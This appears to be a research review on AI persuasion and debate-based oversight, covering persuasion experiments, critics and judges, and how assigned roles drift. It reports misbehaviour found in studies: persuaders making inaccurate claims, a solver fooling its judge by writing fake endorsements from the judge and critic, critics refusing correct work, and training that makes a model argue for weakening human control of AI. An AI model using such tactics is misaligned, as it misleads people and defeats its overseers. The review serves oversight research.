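*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK chatted with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. The model then had two to ten turns to persuade them of its assigned side, and they rated the position again. The experiments covered 707 positions, on subjects such as housing and public sector pay. An average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

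The persuasive effect is the average final rating of people who talked to the persuader minus that of a control group that didn't, adjusted for initial ratings. For example, if the control group ended at 50 and the other group at 59, the effect would be 9 points. Many people moving slightly or a few moving a lot can produce the same average, so this wouldn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

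### Instruction, selection and fine-tuning

Each persuader received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Others included instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or draw out the listener's views before arguing. The most effective prompt, an instruction to use facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Moral appeals and drawing people out worked worse than the basic prompt.

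Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods that they class as post-training, meaning training done after a model's initial training. In the first, they trained two Llama models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. The persuader then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

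The second method, best-of-N selection, added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3 on the two Llama models, an increase of about a third. Imitation, the only method that changed the persuader's weights, added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. So the benefit the paper attributes to persuasion training came from choosing among replies the model could already write.

Selection helped weak models most. It raised the persuasive effect of the small Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their replies vary less, so there is less to choose from.

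Imitating successful conversations is also a mild form of training. Unlike self-play, it doesn't reward the model for winning, so the result can't show what a reward based on human reactions would achieve. The clearest sign that training can matter comes from two versions of GPT-4o that researchers believe are the same size. The March 2025 version moved opinion 3.50 points further than the August 2024 one. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, and may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

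The advantage of the information prompt may not last as models change. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same prompt to newer models arguing about the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants, and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. GPT-5 raised the share of people supporting its side by 20 percentage points with the plain request, but by only 11 with the information prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it by 17 points with the plain request and 20 with the information prompt, though that difference is well within the margin of error.

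All the chatbots argued their assigned side in the first experiment, and in the second only one conversation failed, when Claude presented both sides instead. But both experiments used contested policies, and models concede more often when they must defend a factual falsehood.

### More claims, less accuracy

These experiments can measure whether the advocates told the truth, but not whether listeners reached the right verdict, because a political opinion has no correct answer. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and a version with web search to score each one from 0 to 100. They counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of claims were accurate.

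The table shows what each change did to persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Effect on opinion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt | +2.3 points over the basic prompt, all models | −16 points for GPT-4o (March 2025) and −10 to −14 for GPT-4.5, against other prompts |
| Best-of-N selection, Llama models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
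| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The first row shows that prompting alone can make a model less accurate. GPT-4o was prompted to give high-quality facts, yet 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Selection reduced accuracy much less for a similar gain in persuasion, though in a different set of models.

The number of claims seems to explain most of this. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. When a model makes that many claims, it apparently runs out of facts it can state reliably.

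The false claims seem to be a by-product of the persuasion rather than its source. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but didn't make it more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims also weren't more persuasive once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims.

In the version accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining every effective method. They selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30.0% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly seven inaccurate claims per selected conversation and one per average conversation.

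### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the persuader's weights in response to a simulated audience. They used two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

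For each source, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, who explained their reactions and picked the message they preferred. The researchers trained the model to reproduce the message the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each audience member would say about the messages.

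The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for figures that weren't in the source in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
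|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3 8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3 8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3 8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases but remained a small minority. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, represents an increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

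Some of the invented details are minor. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. The audience saw the messages but not the sources, so it couldn't have noticed either error.

In El and Zou's experiment, as in the mathematics debates, the prompt included an instruction to be honest, but training didn't reward honesty. Yet the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained almost stopped confirming correct solutions, while most of El and Zou's messages stayed accurate. This is probably because the critic gained more by disobeying. It lost votes directly when it conceded, whereas an invented detail may have influenced a simulated shopper only slightly. El and Zou also trained for only one pass over their data.

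A repeat of the experiment used an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training again made the messages more popular, and again increased misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections. But the use of invented figures in elections did not change on average. Training on approval therefore raises approval fairly reliably, while its effect on honesty depends on the audience and the task.

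In one check with real people, 38 participants compared Llama's product descriptions from before and after training. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This suggests the gain in appeal carries over to people, at least in sales. Misleading pitches were too rare to explain much of the gain, so the result doesn't show that people preferred them.

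### Prompted models against expert persuaders

The strongest results in persuading people come from models that had no persuasion training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the information prompt from the earlier project. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win £1,000.

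The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, didn't significantly improve their results. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

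Most of the models' advantage came from speed. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

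These experiments show how persuasive a prompted advocate can be, but they included no trained version for comparison. The small gains from selection in the 2025 project suggest that commercial models may have little left to gain from that method. Neither project tested whether reinforcement learning on human reactions would add more.

### What an opponent would change

The listeners in the 2026 experiments could barely tell when an advocate was making things up. Their impression that an advocate had lied or invented something had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were false. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

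A debater in the bridge example could expose a false claim by quoting page 31, but listeners in persuasion studies seldom challenge claims that way. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the median participant typed 68 words in the whole conversation, while the chatbot wrote 757.

An opponent changes an advocate's incentive much as a penalty for spurious objections changes a critic's. If a claim gains the advocate g points of opinion whether or not it is true, and an opponent exposes a false claim with probability e, at a cost of c points, a false claim gains

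g − e × c.

If the link between claims and persuasion is causal, the 2025 experiments suggest that g, the persuasion gained per claim, is about 0.30 points. Suppose, for illustration, that an advocate loses 2 points each time a false claim is exposed. Lying then reduces persuasion overall once e, the share of false claims the opponent catches, exceeds 15%. With no opponent, e is close to zero, and the advocate loses almost nothing by being careless.

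An opponent might still struggle to answer 37 claims, but debates usually cap the length of speeches. The 2026 result with short messages suggests that such a cap would remove much of the advantage of volume. A model that overwhelms people in open conversation therefore may not overwhelm a judge in a debate with 150-word turns.

For AI safety, these experiments are more direct evidence about consultancy than about debate. They fit the finding that consultants trained against a model judge won more approval without making the judge clearly more accurate. They also suggest that human judges need an opponent more than one might hope, because people don't filter out false claims unaided. Experiments by Khan and colleagues also suggest this, since their human judges did better with two debaters than with one consultant. But those debaters had verified quotations, and political arguments rarely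 have a text that settles the matter.

Debate and persuasion studies also measure different outcomes. A debate judge has to choose the correct answer, while a participant in a persuasion study can move from 20 to 35 on a political scale and still disagree with the advocate. None of the persuasion projects gave listeners a second model to challenge the first, which would have shown how much of the effect remains after a reply.

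## Whether trained opposition serves the judge better than prompted opposition

In the persuasion experiments, the advocate had no opponent. A developer can add one by prompting a model or by training one, which takes considerably more resources. Training is worthwhile only if it improves either the judge's verdicts or the answers that a model learns to give when those verdicts are its reward. The two don't always improve together. In one of the mathematics experiments, the verdicts got worse while the solver's answers got better.

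### Ordinary critiques and the harshest of ten

Arcadia Alignment compared an ordinary prompted critic with a fiercer version of the same critic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), miniF2F (theorems to prove in the proof language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about the rule that turns one coloured grid into another). Arcadia picked questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, to leave room for improvement. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each solution, and the score was the probability it gave to answering "yes, this is correct".

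The judge had scored every combination of solution and critique, so Arcadia could apply best-of-N selection to the solver and the critic separately. For each solution, it chose the harshest of m critiques and took the judge's score for that pairing. The solver then submitted whichever of its n solutions scored highest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge sees no critique and scores a correct program 0.6 and a faulty one 0.8, so selection favours the faulty program. If ordinary critiques lower the scores to 0.5 and 0.3, selection favours the correct one. If the harshest of ten critiques lower them to 0.2 and 0.05, the correct one still wins. The extra hostility changes the scores but not the ranking, and only the ranking affects what the solver submits.

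Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming questions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, because the solver won through the judge's mistakes. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this and also raised accuracy on the Lean proofs. Choosing the harshest of ten critiques made essentially no further difference on programming, puzzles or Lean. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean, and selecting stronger replies added almost nothing.

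Extra critiques did help when Arcadia, in a follow-up, averaged the judge's score over several ordinary critiques instead of keeping the harshest. Averaging improved accuracy a great deal, while selecting the harshest critique made little difference except on programming questions with replies. A developer who can generate ten critiques may therefore do better to average the judge's scores than to select the harshest critique.

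Arcadia doesn't rule out a benefit from optimizing the critic, because its test could easily have missed one. When the solver chooses between only two solutions, even a perfect critic can't improve its accuracy much. Light selection of critiques barely changes the ranking of solutions, and heavy selection relies on a few of the 50 critiques, which makes the estimates noisy. On some tasks, accuracy was already near its ceiling with an ordinary critic. Optimizing the critic may help only once the solver has learned to exploit an ordinary one, and selecting among 50 solutions may not have been enough for that. The debaters also couldn't reason privately, so critics often raised several false alarms before reaching a real flaw, and by then the judge may have stopped trusting them.

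The average also hides differences between questions. Selection helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the harshest critiques tended to be the ones that found an input on which the program failed. One faulty program used a guessed formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. One critique also calculated 6 but called the match an accident, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A harsher critique calculated 4 and presented this as a counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

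The true figure is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first neighbour, one to return and three more on average to reach the second. The winning critique included an input that breaks the program, but its arithmetic was wrong. On another question, where selection lowered accuracy, the critic that wrote the harshest critique worked through an example that the program handled correctly, then insisted that some other example would break it.

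### What an untrained critic needs

Elasky and colleagues studied when one prompted critic helps a weaker judge. Their critic decides for itself whether the solution is right, so it isn't a partisan. They compared the critic with a form of consultancy in which the solver defends its own answer. The judge had to say whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages scores for correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge gains little by accepting everything.

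The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy for each pair of models. It also shows how often, when the judge reached the right verdict, it did its own checking rather than summarise what the speakers had written.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
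|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 points. The share of correct solutions that the judge rejected hardly changed in those pairs. The size of the gain depends partly on wording, since a simpler judge prompt halved the first pair's gain to 7.3 points.

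Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge has to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to summarise. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show whether the failure of just one would have prevented a gain.

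The checking rates also cover only verdicts the judge got right. In an update that added mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separated cases by whether the critic was right. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often accepted the critic's claims without checking them, despite instructions to verify everything. Some of the gap must come from question difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong on hard questions.

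With mathematics included, debate beat consultancy for five of eight combinations of models and task, but that count depends on the baseline. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with a consultant. It scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so the critic seems mainly to have undone the harm from the consultant's advocacy. The gains on puzzles are more solid. The Gemini judge scored 0.906 with debate, 0.766 with a consultant and 0.719 with the solution alone.

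Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 experiments with human debaters, objected in a comment that a critic free to agree makes the setup "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The objection is fair, since these results are evidence about the value of a competent second opinion. A critic trained by its reward to always object would give the judge a much less informative signal.

### Training both players

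Kenton and colleagues tested whether the solver's answers improved on new mathematics problems whose answers were not used in training. The table compares three sources of reward.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge with a critic trained alongside the solver | 74.7% | Held steady |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | Held steady |

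Debate (74.7) closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion (72.6) and training on the truth (77.3). The two-point gain is modest, and its exact size is uncertain. The debate figure pools four runs, the judge-only figure pools three, and the truth figure comes from one. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used the same test results to find each run's peak and to report it. This may slightly inflate debate's figure, since a run that stays near its best for a long time has more chances to record a lucky high.

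Debate helps more by keeping accuracy from falling after its peak than by raising the peak. Suppose, with invented figures, that accuracy stays at about 75% with debate, while with the judge alone it reaches 72.6% after 400 training steps and falls to 62% by step 1,000. A developer who had the correct answers could stop at step 400 and lose only about two points compared with debate, but that developer would train on the answers directly and wouldn't need a judge. A developer without the answers sees only the judge's approval, which keeps rising while accuracy falls, and so has no reason to stop. By step 1,000, accuracy is about 13 points lower than with debate.

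Debate took longer to reach its peak, however, so a developer who can afford only a short run could do better without a critic.

Without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the solver learned to please it. In one late example, the problem describes a boss who adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and a secretary who always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for the typing left after lunch. The solver answered 128, assuming that letter 9 had yet to arrive and that the secretary would type it first. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. The solution included statements that it was sound, written as if by the judge and the absent critic,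 and the judge accepted it, though a critic could have pointed out the error in one sentence about letter 9.

Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led the solver to exploit the judge faster, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

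In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried frozen critics, which they accessed as finished models and did not train. Results were similar to or worse than those with no critic, and they conclude that training the critic together with the solver is essential. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of prompted and trained critics during actual training, but it is much weaker evidence than the main result, because they give no figures for it and don't describe the frozen critics' prompts or abilities.

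### Why the two experiments could both be right

Arcadia found that a prompted critic was enough, but Kenton and colleagues found that it didn't help. Much of this disagreement could be due to a difference in how strongly the solver was optimized. A frozen critic and a frozen judge form a fixed grader. In a commentary on their experiment, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws, however intelligent that source is. Selecting the best of 10 or 20 solutions may be too weak to find the flaws in the critic and judge, whereas a long training run can find them.

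Training, unlike selection, can also teach tricks that work on every question. In an experiment that cut the training data to a fifth, the model trained on correct answers did considerably worse on new problems, while the model trained on the judge's approval lost less of its ability to win approval. This suggests that skill at persuading the judge transfers to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics, perhaps because the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on many different questions.

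The critics' starting ability may matter as much as the pressure. In Arcadia's main experiment, Sonnet 4.6 was much stronger than the judge, so it probably met the first of Elasky and colleagues' conditions without training. In the mathematics experiment, the solver began slightly weaker than its judge. If the frozen critics were no stronger than that solver, the judge had little to learn from them until training improved the critic. But the frozen critics may have been stronger models, and solving problems is a different skill from spotting errors.

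The judges also differed. Arcadia's judge gave a one-word verdict, while the mathematics judge reasoned at length and voted eight times. When Arcadia repeated the programming experiment with a judge that reasoned first, the harshest critiques still added nothing, so the judge's format probably isn't the main explanation.

The task affects how much harm a hostile critic can do. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) compares six critic prompts for data cleaning, ranging from an order to challenge every claim to a short neutral instruction. On an error-detection benchmark, every prompt tested raised the score, by 12 to 27 points. On a benchmark where the model had to write the cleaning procedure, only the two least adversarial prompts helped, by about one point each. Those two produced fewer complaints and so gave the model fewer reasons to spoil correct work, a risk that grows with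 each objection nobody can readily check.

In the mathematics experiment, the critic showed no clear improvement after about the first quarter of the run, yet accuracy held up long afterwards. Perhaps the critic needs training but doesn't need to keep learning, in which case a developer could train one briefly and then freeze it. Or perhaps it has to keep adapting to the solver's new tricks, and its results look flat only because both players are changing. Training one solver against a critic frozen at the one-quarter mark and another against a critic that keeps learning would help separate these explanations, but neither team did this.

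The evidence for training is somewhat more direct for debaters with assigned sides, because Arnesen and colleagues compared the same debater before and after training. But much of the small gain in judge accuracy may have come from longer quotations, which help only a judge who can't read the text.

### Judges who can't use the help

A better opponent doesn't help a judge who can't tell good objections from bad ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this with prompted debaters, 507 human participants and eight model judges. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the technology in question, for example that supersonic airliners never existed.

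Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant lowered it slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, so debate produced a net gain of 15 correct answers and consultancy a net loss of two. Accuracy after debate was still not far above guessing. People who reported at least 75% confidence after reading a debate were right 74% of the time, so a developer could give more weight to confident verdicts. When several people voted after a debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

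Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much accuracy with a consultant as with a debate. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate, which is worse than chance. Of the five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly when the researchers gave it no prior belief. The contrast with people is less clear than the title suggests, because the commercial models were already right at least 84% of the time before any debate and had much less room to improve.

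When the researchers prompted models to hold a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on those questions from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The same arguments can therefore correct one judge and reinforce another's error, so a critic trained to win against one judge might serve the other badly.

Less opposition may work better when the judge is very weak. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares fixed-side debate with a procedure in which two models look for the source of their disagreement and each may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions where the models began by disagreeing, judges were right 62.1% of the time with the collaborative procedure and 49.2% with debate.

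A simplified version of the paper's model explains why. Let q be the chance that the judge picks the right answer when the two models disagree. In a fixed-side debate they always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is q. In the collaborative procedure, let T be the chance that both end on the right answer and F the chance that both end on the wrong one. If the judge accepts whatever they agree on, accuracy is

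T + q(1 − T − F),

which is higher than q whenever T ÷ (T + F) is greater than q. In other words, collaboration is better if the models' agreements are right more often than the judge's own choices would be. A judge who guesses, with q near 0.5, gains as long as the models agree on the truth more often than on an error. For a judge who is right 85% of the time, at least 85% of the agreements would have to be right.

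The paper assumes that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably. Training a model to win undermines that assumption because it removes the model's incentive to adopt its opponent's answer. A developer who has trained a committed critic can't expect its agreement to be informative just because a new prompt tells it to follow this procedure.

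## How stable partisanship is when the setting changes

Besides getting a new prompt, a partisan model may have to debate for twenty turns instead of three, or face a new opponent, judge or subject. The developer may also drop the role and use the same model as an ordinary assistant. Most experiments on these changes use prompted roles. The few on trained roles rarely involve debaters, so some of the evidence comes from work on fictional characters, persuasion and cheating.

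### More turns and other partners

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs drawn from seven models discussed 20 controversial topics, such as zoos and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. One agent in each pair was a supporter and the other an opposer. After every turn, each agent reread the conversation and rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed with six statements about the topic.

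Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to drift towards a neutral rating in both roles. GPT agents in the opposer role went further and became more supportive as the discussion went on. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout, but it also settled on the supportive side in a control without assigned sides, where Claude Haiku 4.5 settled below the midpoint. Grok's firmness may therefore come as much from its own leaning as from its role. Political personas in earlier experiments similarly drifted towards what the model would have said without a persona.

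The prompt was also mild. It told each agent "Intrinsically, you believe in this viewpoint", summarised the case for it and asked for thoughtful contributions to an online forum, but didn't ask the agent to defend the view or to win. The ratings were self-reports, so the speeches may have softened less than the ratings did.

Some speeches did soften when a model debated a copy of itself. Another model scored each turn from 0 to 1 for several traits. Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, averaged 0.84 for agreement and 0.03 for rebuttal, although its two copies had opposite views to express. Grok averaged 0.12 for agreement and 0.19 for rebuttal.

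Replacing the copy with a different model changed how the agents wrote. Ko and Geiping turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and compared where conversations ended. They measured how far a model moved towards its partner as

pull = ((m − a) · (b − a)) ÷ |b − a|².

Here a is where the model ends up when it debates a copy of itself, b is where the partner ends up when it debates a copy of itself, and m is where the model ends up when it debates the partner. A pull of 0 means the model didn't move toward b, and a pull of 1 means it moved all the way to b. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. A drift rate measured against one opponent may therefore not hold against another.

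However, agents can write alike without agreeing. Grok agents in opposite roles ended up close together in the embedding, but their ratings stayed apart. Every model also moved further sideways than towards its partner, though random variation between conversations probably accounts for some of that.

Sustained pressure from an opponent has a clearer effect. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, had one copy of Qwen3-235B defend an argument while another attacked it for ten rounds. The defender became more likely to switch sides with every round. Giving it a description of its opponent made no significant difference, but it switched significantly more often when the opponent wove invented personal experience into its rebuttals, such as, in the bridge example, a claim to have watched the deck sag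 under a lorry. The defender's instructions allowed it to reconsider, so the experiment shows what a prompted advocate does when it has permission to switch sides.

A model that changes its position may later move back. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) includes a transcript in which a user repeats the same disagreement without new evidence, and by the fifth turn the model is arguing fully for the opposite side. The researchers scored each turn separately because a model can give up its position, partly return to it and give it up again. Checking only the final position would miss some of these changes.

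Nobody seems to have tested trained debaters or critics over so many turns. The debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained spoke at most twice each, and the critic in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues spoke once. The trained critic that agreed at first and attacked at the end changed its position as a learned tactic, not through drift.

### Why a prompted role fades

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot different instructions, such as always replying in French, and let them talk for eight rounds. Llama 2 70B, an older model, gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. A debater that did the same would in effect be conceding to its opponent.

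Li and colleagues suspected that the model pays less and less attention to the start of the conversation. In a smaller Llama model, they measured how much attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes, went to the instructions. It stayed roughly level within a turn and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The drop coincided with the drift, which doesn't prove that one caused the other, but artificially strengthening attention to the instructions did help the model keep to them.

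In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024), agents with assigned nationalities discussed questions in groups. About once in 2,000 interactions, an agent claimed a nationality other than its own, usually because the previous message had mentioned it. According to Ko and Geiping, instructions encouraging debate made personas in this study less stable.

Newer models stay in character longer but still drift. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually fell out of character, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards those they gave without a character. The conversations always fitted within the models' context windows, so the models still had access to their instructions.

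Fidelity fell faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character. A debate is more like the interview because every turn is about the assigned side, and debates are far shorter than 100 rounds. Prompted debaters should therefore drift less than these characters did, though an opponent's arguments put pressure on them that a recipe request doesn't.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of the default character a model returns to. Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation in the default role minus the average across the other roles. Pushing a model along this axis towards the assistant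 made it harder to talk into playing harmful characters, and pushing it the other way made it more likely to take on new identities.

The study shows how close some roles are to the default assistant, although it is about models leaving that role and a debater that softens is probably sliding back towards it. The lawyer role is close to the assistant end of the axis, and models asked to play a lawyer usually kept describing themselves as an AI that could give legal advice. "Zealot" was among the roles least like the assistant in two of the three models. A prompted debater may therefore be an assistant doing a lawyer's job, still with the assistant's habits of balance and courtesy. Nobody has measured where debaters fall on the axis.

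The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a model's next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. In a debate, the latest message is usually the opponent's speech. If the result carries over to debates, repeating the assigned side in every turn's prompt should help a debater hold that side more than stating it firmly once at the start.

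### Rewarding a model for staying in role

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to keep its role so that it could simulate people for testing chatbots. Prompted models did this poorly. Simulated patients with depression recovered after a few kind words, and simulated students dropped their preferred way of learning as soon as a teacher tried another.

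They measured consistency in three ways, each time with a second model as the judge:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the speaker's lines that fit its instructions.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, after the first, that contradict none of the speaker's earlier lines.
- Q&A consistency compares answers to questions about the character, inferred from the conversation so far, with answers taken from the original description.

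Suppose the debater defending "yes, the lorry may cross" makes five speeches and admits in the third that the limit is 10 tonnes. The other four speeches fit its instructions, so its prompt-to-line score is 0.8. The third speech contradicts the first two, and the fourth and fifth contradict the third. Of the four speeches after the first, only the second is consistent with everything before it, so the line-to-line score is 0.25. A debater that conceded in its opening speech and in every speech after it would score 0 on prompt-to-line consistency and 1 on line-to-line consistency. Only prompt-to-line consistency measures whether an advocate has kept its side, and Abdulhai and colleagues used it as the reward.

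Reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's prompt-to-line score by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% when it played a student and 37.6% when it played a patient. These must be relative gains, since the untrained model had scored 0.82 as a student in an earlier test and the maximum is 1. If the starting scores matched that test, the trained scores would be about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. Training the model to imitate dialogues helped less. The gains held in longer conversations, which were tested up to 60 turns.

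This is the best evidence that training can stop a role from fading, although the roles were ordinary people, not advocates. Rewarding consistency would also produce a different debater from rewarding wins, because a weak defence of the assigned side would score as well as a strong one, and a debater could get the full reward by repeating itself. The researchers warn that their reward may penalise justified changes of mind. That is a flaw in a simulated patient, but it is closer to what a debater needs, since a debater has to keep arguing after an honest speaker would have stopped.

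### Without the role prompt

A debater trained to win might stay argumentative even when nobody has given it a side. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by removing the debate prompt and examining the model as an ordinary assistant. Kenton and colleagues list the connection between debate training and behaviours such as sycophancy, persuasion and deception as future work.

The closest experiment is in *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 truthful arguments for claims on uncontroversial topics. They then simulated users who doubted a claim, gave Qwen no instruction to persuade them, and used another model to check whether Qwen tried to anyway. The table shows how often it did.

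| Type of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

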